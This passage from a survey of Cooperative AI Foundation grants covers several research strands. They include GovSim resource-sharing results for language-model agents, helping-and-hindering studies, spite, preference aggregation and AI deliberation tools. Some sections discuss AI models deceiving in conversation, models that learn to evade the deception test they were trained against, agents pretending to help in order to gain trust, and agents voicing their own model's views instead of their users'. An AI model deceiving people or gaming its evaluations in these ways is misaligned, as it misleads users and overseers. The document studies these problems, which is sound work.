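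A possible solution is a scoring rule from forecasting that rewards honest probabilities. Suppose an agent says it will send good data with probability *p*. Its penalty is (1 − *p*)² if it does and *p*² if it does not. An agent with a true probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21 if it says so and 0.30 if it claims to be certain, so exaggerating adds 0.09. If the trust it won from its partner by exaggerating were worth 2 to the agent, the penalties would have to be more than 22 times larger to keep it honest. Someone would also have to check whether the data were good.

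### What the foundation's money added

The contracts paper by Christoffersen and colleagues does not appear on the foundation's grants lists. Hadfield-Menell later received money from the foundation, but for the Melting Pot contest. The contracts paper came out two months before the first version of Gerstgrasser and Parkes's paper and offers a stronger guarantee about total reward. Its contracts also require consent, which counts in their favour under the foundation's idea of differential progress.

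Gerstgrasser and Parkes's method applies more widely than contracts do, and can also be used to find threats, because a leader can commit without anyone's agreement. Researchers were already studying Stackelberg equilibria for security and for the design of economic rules, and one earlier training method is a special case of Gerstgrasser and Parkes's. The foundation's grant therefore probably helped to speed up and generalise existing research.

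Halpern's subject was well established too, and his earlier work had other funders. The most distinctive part of his grant was the work on making signals reliable, which is closer to commitment and verification than defining intent is. Hatz's project seems the least likely to have gone ahead without a funder like the foundation, because its main subject is the dual-use problem. Other charities do fund related work. For example, Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security offers grants typically from $10,000 to over $300,000, enough to cover any of these three projects.

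As the foundation describes them, none of the three grants was for building a device that would hold one company's agent to a rule that another company relies on. Christoffersen and colleagues do not provide such a device either. In their model, an agent cannot break a contract because the environment changes its rewards automatically.

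## Grants to measure cooperation

The foundation spent more on studying how cooperatively AI systems behave, and why, than on devices for binding them. Five grants for such studies total about $1.7 million at typical exchange rates. Conitzer's laboratory, the four grants for multi-agent learning, the Melting Pot contest and the three grants on commitment, intention and coercion received about $1.5 million in total.

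| Recipients | Amount | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–2025 | Negotiation, deception and related abilities of language models |
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | 2024–2025 | How people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another |
| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–2026 | Standard metrics of cooperation |
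| Max Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | $293,574 | 2024–2026 | How norms of cooperation emerge among self-interested agents |
| Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–2026 | How models acquire goals such as spite |

### Five agents and a lake

Kleiman-Weiner's project includes work on GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), in which language-model agents share a resource that regrows. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, April 2024) introduced the simulation. Kleiman-Weiner was one of three lead authors, and the team thanked the foundation for funding. Because the paper appeared early in the grant's first year, the grant probably contributed more to extending the benchmark than to creating it.

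In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

1. Every agent privately decides how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once.
2. Everyone learns what each agent caught.
3. The agents talk freely.
4. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good.

A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a shared pasture and factories on a shared river.

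If the lake holds *h* tons, the largest sustainable catch is *h*/2, the largest *x* for which 2(*h* − *x*) is at least *h*. When the lake is full, each of the five agents can therefore take 10 tons every month.

Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each. That leaves 40 tons, so the lake starts the second month with 80. For the lake to refill, the agents can catch only 30 tons that month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 26 tons and the others get 16 each. If every agent had taken 10 tons a month, each would have gotten 20, so the greedy agent gains 6 tons while the other four lose 16 in total.

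The outcome is worse if the agents don't adjust. If they all go back to 10 tons each, the lake starts the third month with 60 tons and the fourth with 20, and they empty it that month.

The benchmark's main measure is survival time, the number of months for which the stock stays above 5 tons. The survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12 months. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version of the game, with all five agents using the same model. These were the best results in 2024:

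| Model | Survival rate | Average survival (months) | Average total per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |

The other eight models in the main comparison never lasted the full year. Most exhausted the resource in the first month, before the agents could talk. All these models are now old, so the table is mainly of historical interest.

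Conversation mattered for the models that could use it. When the researchers removed the discussions, agents built on the four models with the highest survival rates overused the resource by 22%. More than half of what agents said was negotiation, and only 1% was excuses or punishment, according to GPT-4-turbo's classification. (A human checker agreed with its more detailed labels 72% of the time.)

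The agents in GovSim could agree on quotas, but nothing enforced the agreements. However, the simulation accurately reports every catch, so the agents don't have to verify each other's catches. Real fishing fleets, or companies whose AI agents share a computing budget, would have to arrange their own verification.

Piatti and colleagues also tested how well a norm survives the arrival of an outsider. Four GPT-4o agents played together for three months, then a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and no knowledge of the earlier months. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average total per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

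### What a survival score measures

A group may empty the lake because its members are greedy or because they can't work out what will happen. To separate these causes, Piatti and colleagues gave each model 150 short problems on each of four skills. Accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch when deciding alone accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models, and accuracy at working out the sustainable limit from beliefs about the other agents accounted for 82%. No model chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time when it decided alone. Low survival scores in 2024 therefore at least partly reflected poor planning.

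Another experiment supports this reading. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave a specific amount and warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than that. Groups lasted four months longer on average. They connect this result to "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gives the agent the answer to its arithmetic problem, so the improvement may not come from moral reasoning.

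The results were fairly easy to reproduce. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues reran the fishing version three times per model in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). Groups of GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 all lasted 12 months, while groups of GPT-4o-mini lasted one month without the extra sentence and 12 with it.

They then mixed the models. In one conversation, after a GPT-4o-mini agent called Luke had taken 20 tons, a DeepSeek agent called John proposed a limit of 10 tons each to keep the lake healthy, and Luke agreed. If the other four had taken 10 tons that month, as in the example above, the sustainable share would have fallen to 8 tons, and the agreed limit would still have emptied the lake.

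| Group | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 |

GPT-4-turbo had a perfect score with copies of itself, so the last row suggests that a model's behavior with its own copies is a poor basis for judging it. The Melting Pot experiments had already suggested the same about trained agents.

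Survival also depends on how the experimenters describe the problem. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version with the same mathematics in which housemates must remove rubbish before it makes the house unlivable. Of the 11 models they tested in both settings, three always lasted 12 months at the lake and eight did so in the house. The agents often discussed taking turns in the house but never at the lake. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models may be more motivated to avoid a loss than to make a gain, or may have picked up human habits about chores. Either way, a survival rate from one scenario is weak evidence of a general tendency to cooperate.

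### GovSim in 2026

Researchers have since mostly changed the game instead of repeating it with each new model, and survival rates comparable to those in the 2024 table are hard to find for the leading models of 2026. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies relationships between agents, still used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. *Theory of Scene* (2026) keeps the lake but removes the discussions. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) adds an agent with the right to seize everything left in the pool, because GovSim gave all agents equal rights.

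The most informative of these variants lets the agents write their own laws. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents can fine one another for taking too much, move resources between members or expel someone. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the full-group survival rate by 22.5 percentage points. When the lake could not feed all five, the advantage disappeared. The agents drafted laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down.

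Those votes may not have been failures of cooperation. An agent that refuses to expel a colleague may be protecting that colleague or failing to accept what the numbers imply, and a survival rate does not distinguish between the two.

More capable models are not reliably more cooperative. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation and capable models failed even when they had nothing to lose by coordinating. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas. In GovSim's fishing scenario, by contrast, a selfish agent with good foresight has a reason to limit its catch, because it will fish the same lake again next month. A high GovSim score may therefore come from foresight and reveal little about how the model would treat a partner it will never meet again.

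### Judging who helped

Gerstenberg and Sadigh study how one agent affects another, whereas GovSim's scores describe a group. Their central idea is that an agent helped if the outcome would have been worse without that agent, and hindered if the outcome would have been better. Gerstenberg applies the same idea to colliding objects in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*. To judge whether one ball caused another to go through a gate, people imagine the scene without the first ball.

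The closest published match to the grant is a study of 450 people by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*. Sadigh did not co-author it, and it is unclear how much of the study the grant funded. Participants watched animations in which a red agent tries to reach a star before time runs out, while a blue agent can move boxes to clear red's path or block it.

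The researchers' model estimates blue's intention and the difference blue made. It infers the intention by finding which goal would make blue's moves sensible. To estimate the difference, it removes blue, simulates red's journey many times with some randomness, and counts how often the result changes. If red reached the star but fails in 80 of 100 simulations without blue, blue's difference is 80%.

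The first experiment used 30 animations. Separate groups of 50 people rated blue's intention, the likely result without blue, blue's effort, and blue's responsibility for what happened. On scales of 0 to 100, this formula fitted the responsibility ratings best:

responsibility = 2.7 + 0.69 × intention + 0.25 × difference

When blue certainly meant to help, the formula gives about 97 if red would certainly have failed alone and about 72 if red would have succeeded anyway. Most of blue's credit therefore comes from good intentions, and in this experiment a formula with intention alone did almost as well (a correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings, against 0.93 for the full formula).

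Difference mattered more in the second experiment, where blue could pretend. In one animation, blue picks up a box as if to move it out of the way but leaves it where it was, so red has to turn back and runs out of time. The weights were 0.38 for intention and 0.55 for difference. The combined formula again fitted the average ratings best, but it best described only 14 of the 50 individuals, so people evidently disagree about how much each part should count.

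The third experiment is a problem for using human judgements as the standard for AI. Some participants watched blue hinder red in the same way twice, and others saw only the second round. Wu and colleagues estimate that people who saw only the second round rated blue's responsibility at about 91 and red's at about 21. Those who saw both rounds rated blue's at about 69 and red's at about 61, because they blamed red for not having learned from the first. A metric fitted to such judgements would treat a repeat offender more leniently than a first-time one, which is the opposite of what a buyer of AI agents would want.

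Another difficulty is that the result depends on what an agent is compared with. Suppose four agents at the lake take 10 tons each and a fifth takes 12, so the next month starts with 96 tons. Without the fifth agent, the lake would have been full, so by that comparison it hindered the others. But it helped them compared with a greedy agent that takes 20 tons, which would have reduced the next month's starting stock to 80. *Measuring cooperation with counterfactual planning* uses the second kind of comparison, judging an agent against what a self-interested actor would have done in its place. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that how people choose the relevant alternative is still an open question.

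Other researchers have already adapted these animations to test AI models. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023) showed models 24 still images from an earlier version of the study and asked them to rate whether blue was helping and estimate whether red would have succeeded without it. The paper then compared their answers with people's. This tests whether a model recognises help, but not whether it helps others.

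### Outcomes, conversations and spite

Chakraborty and Wellman aim to develop rigorous measurements of cooperation that anyone with a new agent can run quickly, whether the agent was trained with reinforcement learning or built on a language model. The Cooperative AI Foundation says their metrics are meant to reward agents for how much they care about others' welfare and how creatively and competently they promote it. In December 2024, the work was at an early stage and the foundation listed no publications from it.

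A more common approach is to count actions. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes indicators such as the share of cooperative moves and the probability that an agent forgives a defection. Such counts can miss benefits lost to excessive caution. In one of Curvo and colleagues' results, GPT-4o agents never exceeded the sustainable share, so a count of greedy actions gives them a perfect score. But they were so cautious that each caught only 71 tons in a year, when 120 was possible. An outcome metric would record this loss of two fifths of the possible catch.

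Measuring cooperation by outcomes requires deciding whose welfare counts and how to compare it. In the Concordia contest, Smith and colleagues tried to avoid the comparison by choosing scenarios in which they already knew what cooperative behaviour looked like. That is reasonable for a contest with five scenarios but would not work for a general tool meant for unfamiliar settings.

Jaques and Levine's grant was for a benchmark in which language models converse with people. The benchmark was to cover negotiating, deceiving, modelling other agents and reasoning about morality. The foundation hoped that the results would help people defend themselves against deceptive or coercive models and lead to better algorithms for cooperation. Research specifically on cooperation in language models was lacking when the grant began. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*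 (2023) reported that existing studies measured relevant features of the models, but that its authors knew of none specifically about cooperation.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) deals with one of the four abilities, but its connection to the grant is unconfirmed. As the title indicates, it covers both measuring deception in conversation and reducing it with reinforcement learning.

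Taylor's project is about causes. An agent has an other-regarding goal if it wants others to get what they want or, in the harmful case of spite, wants them not to. In the earlier example of two firms, sabotage makes firm A lose 1 unit and firm B lose 4, so a selfish agent acting for firm A has no reason to carry it out unless it has bound itself to. A spiteful agent would do it without being bound if it valued each unit firm B lost at more than a quarter of a unit of its own. Paying the spiteful agent would not help firm B, since it would still want to attack.

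Developers are unlikely to train a model to be spiteful on purpose, but training might produce spite by accident. In a zero-sum game, an agent that wants to score highly and an agent that wants its rival to do badly earn the same reward, so the reward alone can't determine which goal an agent learns. Taylor's hypothesis, as the Cooperative AI Foundation describes it, is that a model may be more likely to acquire a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with that goal. If so, developers could reduce the risk of spite by changing that earlier data.

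### Whether better measurement is a neutral good

The argument for funding measurement is that it should help anyone who wants AI to be safe, without itself giving agents new power. In November 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* described a possible approach in which researchers would find out which properties of agents cause good or bad outcomes in groups, then test agents for those properties. The results could inform design and regulation. Both steps are necessary, because a reliable score for forgiveness, for instance, is of little use to a regulator who doesn't know whether forgiving agents make a market more stable or easier to cheat.

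The main objection is that a test can become a training target. Suppose a benchmark gives each conversation a deception score between 0 and 1. A developer can subtract the score from a model's reward to make the model more honest or, with no new research, add it to make the model more deceptive. Piatti and colleagues published GovSim's entire code, so anyone can train a model on it, but publishing the code also allowed four students in Amsterdam to check the results.

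Even a well-meaning developer can get a misleading result by training a model against the test used to evaluate it. Suppose a model deceives in 20% of conversations and the test detects four fifths of those cases, for a measured rate of 16%. The developer then trains the model until the measured rate is 1%. If the training reduced every kind of deception equally, the true rate is now 1.25%. If it reduced only the kinds the test detects, the undetected 4% remains and the true rate is 5%. At worst, the model has learned to deceive in ways the test misses, and the true rate may not have fallen much.

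Research on helping and hindering is dual-use in a more direct way. Wu and colleagues produced the scenes in which blue pretends by giving blue one goal for what happens to red and another for what red believes about blue. Blue then used a model of how red infers intentions to choose actions that looked helpful. An AI system that understood human judgements of help this well could gain trust it did not deserve. The experiment adds little to this danger, since its agents operate on a small grid and people often recognized the pretence.

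GovSim has a milder version of the problem. The models that lasted longest were good at forming beliefs about other agents, which is one of the abilities the foundation calls dual-use. Training a model to do well in the lake scenario might improve its ability to predict and exploit partners as well as its restraint. It would also improve planning and arithmetic, but laboratories are working on those anyway.

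How much a measurement favours cooperation depends on its design. The Cooperative AI Foundation preferred metrics that distinguish good uses from bad, so a negotiation test would need to record what the other party ends up with as well as how often the model gets its way. The foundation also wanted resistance to exploitation, and GovSim's greedy newcomer is a simple test of it. Keeping some test scenarios secret would help because developers could not train on them, though outsiders would find the scores harder to check.

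A seller might well pay for a model that scores higher on deception, but hardly anyone has a commercial reason to want a spiteful model, because it would give up its owner's money to hurt others. If Taylor's hypothesis is right, developers could use the finding to choose which data to remove. A saboteur could also use it to choose which data to add, but there are far more developers than saboteurs. Taylor's project was by far the cheapest of the five.

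## Mediation, negotiation and collective decisions

The two grants closest to mediation went to Harvard researchers and total about $447,000. Ariel Procaccia received $233,264 to work out how one AI system should act for a group of people who want different things. Finale Doshi-Velez received $213,707 to develop AI support for humanitarian negotiators. Neither grant was for a mediator to which AI agents delegate their moves, like the one in the data-sharing game.

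### Three meanings of mediation

People use the word, or a similar one, for three different things. Suppose again that two firms must decide whether to exchange good data.

- A **delegated mediator** makes the move for each firm's AI agent if the agent chooses to hand over the decision.
- A **common-ground tool** helps people find terms or a statement they can all accept. It might draft a data-sharing agreement for the firms' managers, who would still decide whether to sign.
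- **Preference aggregation** merges several people's preferences into one decision. If the firms jointly owned an AI system, an aggregation rule could determine how that system behaves.

Preference aggregation is mediation only in a loose sense, because it starts after the parties have accepted that they will decide jointly. A fair rule may make people more willing to share a system, but it does not stop anyone from leaving.

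### Voting and Nash welfare

Procaccia's project compared two ways of aggregating preferences over policies, an AI system's rules for choosing actions. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share a system and score three possible policies:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Carla | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 100 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 | 245 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

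If they vote for their favourites, A wins by two votes to one. A also wins under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second (A gets 4 points, B 3 and C 2). Nash welfare, the product of everyone's scores, selects B. A product falls sharply when any one score is low, so Ana's and Ben's high scores for A do not make up for Carla's 1.

Adding up the scores is simpler, but the result depends on the scale each person uses. If Carla doubled all her scores without changing her preferences, the sum would select B instead of A. The vote would stay the same, and Nash welfare would still select B because all three products would double.

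However, Nash welfare depends on where each person's scale starts. If Carla added 10 to all her scores, the products would be 1,100 for A and 735 for B, and A would win. John Nash, who proposed the method for bargaining in 1950, measured each party's gain over what it would get without an agreement. Ana, Ben and Carla have no such starting point, since the shared system will do something whether or not they agree.

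### What the aggregation grant produced

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) develops the voting approach. It has the same title as the grant and acknowledges partial support from the foundation and from Canadian and American public funders.

The main obstacle to voting on policies is their number. In experiments by Alamdari and colleagues, the system could be in 243 situations and had six possible actions. That allows about 10^189 policies, too many for anyone to rank, even counting only those that never choose at random. Alamdari and colleagues instead describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a geometric shape, and a person's ranking of a policy corresponds to the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies that person likes less. A policy's Borda count is the sum of these shares across people.

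The paper also studies a rule called max-quantile, which makes the lowest of these shares as high as possible. With only three policies to choose from, the rule would select B, everyone's second choice, because A is Carla's last choice and C is Ana's and Ben's. The paper proves that there is always a policy that is, for each person, at least as good as about 37% (exactly 1/*e*) of all possible policies, no matter how many people there are or how much they disagree.

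The guarantee cannot be much higher. Suppose three people each want the system to avoid a different one of three actions. If it takes each action a third of the time, each person prefers this to 4/9 of all mixtures, or about 44%. Any other mixture takes at least one action more often, which leaves the person who wants to avoid that action worse off. As the number of people and actions grows, the highest share that can be guaranteed to everyone falls towards 37%.

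The experiments simulated an inspector who can monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. Each person cares about particular warehouses and loses reward when something goes wrong there. Each person's score ranges from 0 for the worst possible policy to 1 for the best. In the table, a lower Gini index means a more equal outcome, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the scores.

| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
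|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The first two rules did badly partly because the researchers gave people penalties on very different scales, to show what happens when a rule is sensitive to scale. In the five-person test, one person's penalties were up to 20 times as large as another's. Putting everyone on a common scale first would probably have narrowed the gap.

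The paper covers only part of the original plan. It uses Nash welfare to judge the outcomes but does not test a rule that maximises it. The Cooperative AI Foundation also said the project would learn people's preferences from their behaviour and ask people to assess the resulting policies. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the preferences have already been learned accurately, and their experiments involve no human judges.

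People may also lie about their preferences. Under the Borda count, Carla could pretend that B was her favourite and force a tie between A and B, when an honest vote would give her A, the policy she likes least. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Procaccia is a co-author, and the paper acknowledges grants from the foundation. One of the rules it studies is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's answer matters only if they are picked.

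In the three-person example, random dictatorship would choose A two thirds of the time and C one third. The average scores would be 7 for Ana, 7 for Ben and 4 for Carla. Policy B would give Ana and Ben the same scores but Carla 5, so here ensuring honesty lowers Carla's score by one point. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive rules that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. They illustrate their rules with real preferences on questions such as who should receive a kidney, though the theory assumes that a weighted list of features can represent each person's preferences.

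### Support for humanitarian negotiators

Doshi-Velez's grant runs from 2024 to 2027. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, her project builds on coalition games, in which each possible group of parties can achieve a certain amount together. Researchers usually look for the best group, but a negotiator also has to know how to assemble it over several rounds.

For example, suppose an aid agency wants to take food through an area that a governor and a militia both partly control. It can reach 500 families with the militia's consent alone, 300 with the governor's alone, and 900 with both. Whichever party it approaches first will agree. If that is the militia, the governor will join half the time, but if it is the governor, the militia will join only a fifth of the time. Approaching the militia first therefore reaches 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 900 = 700 families on average, while approaching the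 governor first reaches 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 900 = 420. The best coalition includes both parties in either case, but the order of the talks changes the average by 280 families.

The project was to use multi-agent reinforcement learning to find coalition-forming strategies that take several goals into account. Language models would extract the relevant facts from unstructured case files. The researchers would then test the system with ordinary people in invented scenarios and with teams of frontline negotiators, who bargain for access and safety in conflict zones.

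The foundation excludes most text summarisation from this area, according to its page on AI for human cooperation. Extracting facts from case files would probably not have qualified the project for the portfolio without the coalition strategies.

Negotiators may not want AI to recommend strategies. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of AI support for preparing negotiations, cites field research in which practitioners valued AI for finding and organising information but resisted systems that turned judgements about context into recommendations. In interviews for *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024), 13 experienced negotiators wanted help with analysing cases and generating ideas, but worried about confidentiality and bias. The 2024 study also tested ChatGPT-based versions of standard planning tools on two real cases.

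In July 2025, the foundation listed no results from the grant. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) is close to the grant's subject and draws on both coalition research and a field manual for humanitarian negotiators, but it is unclear whether the grant funded any of this work. The field tests matter most because a strategy that works against simulated militias may fail against real ones.

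Even if the system succeeds, it will be a mediator only in some cases. An aid agency negotiating for access is one of the parties, so software that advises it is more like a skilled assistant than a neutral third party. The same software supports mediation if the agency is trying to reconcile two armed groups. It is also dual-use, because it could help a militia find allies to block food aid, although the intended users make the project easier to defend.

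### The group-statement system in *Science*

The best-known tool for finding common ground, the Habermas Machine, came from Google DeepMind and had no listed grant from the foundation. Tessler and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2024 and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. David Parkes, a co-author, also held the foundation's grant on agents that commit first.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, explain how it chooses a statement for a group:

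1. Each member writes an opinion on the question.
2. A language model writes 16 possible group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
3. The system repeats this until it has four winners.
4. The members rank those four themselves, and the same voting rule picks the final statement.

Members can also criticise a draft, and the system revises it. P2P Foundation's *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination* reports that 5,734 people took part and that they preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The groups also moved towards a common position. However, agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a deal, because nobody has to give anything up to endorse a statement.

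Chooi and colleagues, who include Procaccia and had some funding from the foundation, criticise the Habermas Machine's voting rule. The machine uses the Schulze method, under which an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes always wins. In the example with Ana, Ben and Carla, this rule would select A, which Carla likes least. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average across their experiments, but this does not guarantee that they would in every group.

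Suppose the language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and regards the neutral statements as equally good, the Schulze method picks the insult. Chooi and colleagues propose giving every group veto power in proportion to its size. A group that makes up 30% of the participants can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. The insulted minority could block the insult if it made up more than 1% of the participants, because its members prefer the other 99 statements.

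To find an acceptable statement, their method generates many statements, then repeatedly picks a person at random and removes the statement that person likes least, until one remains. The number of statements needed does not depend on the size of the population, but it is large. Their formula requires about 10,800 statements to be 95% sure of satisfying the veto rule to within a margin of 0.1. The first person would have to find the worst of all 10,800. People could compare two statements at a time instead, but this would take about 58 million comparisons in total. These figures guarantee the result even in the worst case, and simpler methods may often do well enough. A practical version would probably rely on models to predict most of the answers, and would then be only as fair as those predictions.

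In simulations with preferences that ChatGPT generated, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a sizeable minority would have vetoed. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly did better, except when the researchers had not tuned them properly to the population.

Procaccia also took part in a field project with a related method, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025). Between April and July 2024, the team worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders to produce joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side accepted. This is impressive during a war, but peacebuilders already want an agreement, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would work with people who do not.

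### AI representatives and the foundation's other work

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also supported this subject outside its research grants. In October 2025, its *What Would Success Look Like?* reported on discussions about AI in public decisions at the foundation's retreat. Participants recommended starting with low-stakes uses, for example in local government. They also warned against reducing deliberation to a collection of fixed preferences, because people may change their minds as they learn. The policy aggregation grant has this limitation, since its methods treat preferences as given. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Evens Foundation also supported a nine-month project by the Brussels institute FARI to build a "synthetic citizenry sandbox".

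The most thoroughly documented project is Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built it during a 2026 research fellowship run by AI Safety South Africa, and Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, co-wrote the paper. An agent interviews its user, remembers their views and joins discussions when they are absent. The agents propose and rank statements, and the Schulze method determines the winner. Each agent represents one person, so Habermolt combines a common-ground tool with preference aggregation and has no delegated mediator.

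*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied 140 deliberations with 159 agents and found signs that the agents often expressed their underlying language model's views instead of their users'. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion (1 means identical), compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who agreed to an interview may have had more distinctive views.

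Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through a site-hosted agent ever revised one. Low and colleagues therefore could not rely on users to catch mistakes. Corrections also applied only to an agent's later statements, so a very active agent could leave many wrong opinions uncorrected.

The Habermolt paper also reports a trade-off between statements that represent everyone and statements that a policymaker could act on, but the evidence for it is mixed. Two language models compared each method's statements with those of a simple baseline, from the point of view of each user's agent. The method that asked for specific proposals won 26% of comparisons according to the GPT judge but 87% according to the Claude judge. Habermolt's own method won 62% and 93%, respectively. Both judges rated the specific statements much easier to act on, and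 the Claude judge's scores suggest that specificity reduces support only slightly.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026), Low and Duys acknowledge that someone could distort the outcome by sending several agents or instructing one to exaggerate. Preventing this would require verifying that each agent belongs to a different person. They also concede that predicting what people would say does not give an agent a mandate to act for them.

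The Cooperative AI Foundation co-hosted a workshop on AI for democracy in Seoul in July 2026. Its account of the event, *Supercooperation* (2026), describes Team Mirai, a Japanese party that uses a chatbot to turn citizens' problems into draft policies. The party receives the chatbot's summary only after the citizen has confirmed it. On divisive questions, the party takes no position and holds a direct vote.

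Participants noted that AI becomes less useful when people want opposing things, which is when they most need a mediator. The Cooperative AI Foundation also reports that, in a poll of 57 participants, the most widely shared view was that political incentives would make most of today's AI tools for cooperation ineffective. Attendees included people who build such tools and researchers who study how AI could concentrate power, so the result may partly reflect concerns that some of them already had.

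### Which kind of mediation the foundation paid for

Preference aggregation received the most money, through Procaccia's $233,264 grant. His group's later work on vetoes extended this research to tools for finding common ground. Doshi-Velez's grant funded support for human negotiators, which counts as mediation when the negotiators act as go-betweens. Both projects match what the foundation asked for under "AI for human cooperation".

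None of the foundation's published grants up to July 2025 had a delegated mediator for AI agents as its main purpose. Ivanov and colleagues trained such a mediator by reinforcement learning, but they are not among the recipients. CoopEval, which the foundation partly funded, tested mediators but did not develop one that companies could use for their own agents.

Other funders also supported research on preference aggregation. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, funded *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) under a project on combining people's safety preferences for AI systems. The foundation's support may have led Procaccia's group to study policies and group statements sooner, but his wider research on voting did not depend on it. Doshi-Velez's plan to test coalition strategies with working negotiators is more unusual, and its funding continues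 into 2027.

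## Verification and the 2026 fund for multi-agent safety

None of the grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed by December 2024 or added in July 2025 has verification as its stated subject. Halpern's plan to make agents' signals reliable probably came closest. The foundation may have funded other relevant work, because it said in July 2025 that it had made four more grants that year, which it had not yet described. A page on its blog with the same title as the 2024 list is now dated 20 April 2026, but it is probably the old list with a new date, because it appears between posts from 2024 and 2022.

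The foundation invited work on verification in 2025 as part of its area on transparency. A British government programme called Scaling Trust provided more money for the subject, and in June 2026 the foundation and four partners announced a joint fund that also covers it. By then, the foundation's staff had changed how they described the problem they wanted researchers to solve.

### From cooperative abilities to failures

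The foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) in February 2025. The report began with what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, whereas the 2020 agenda began with the abilities that cooperation needs. Seven of the report's 44 authors had received grants from the foundation, though the report includes a disclaimer that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

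Hammond and colleagues distinguish three types of failure:

- **Miscoordination** occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two robots from one warehouse might block each other in a corridor.
- **Conflict** occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in the data-sharing game.
- **Collusion** is cooperation that people do not want, for example between sellers who should be competing.

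They also identify seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Risk factor | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
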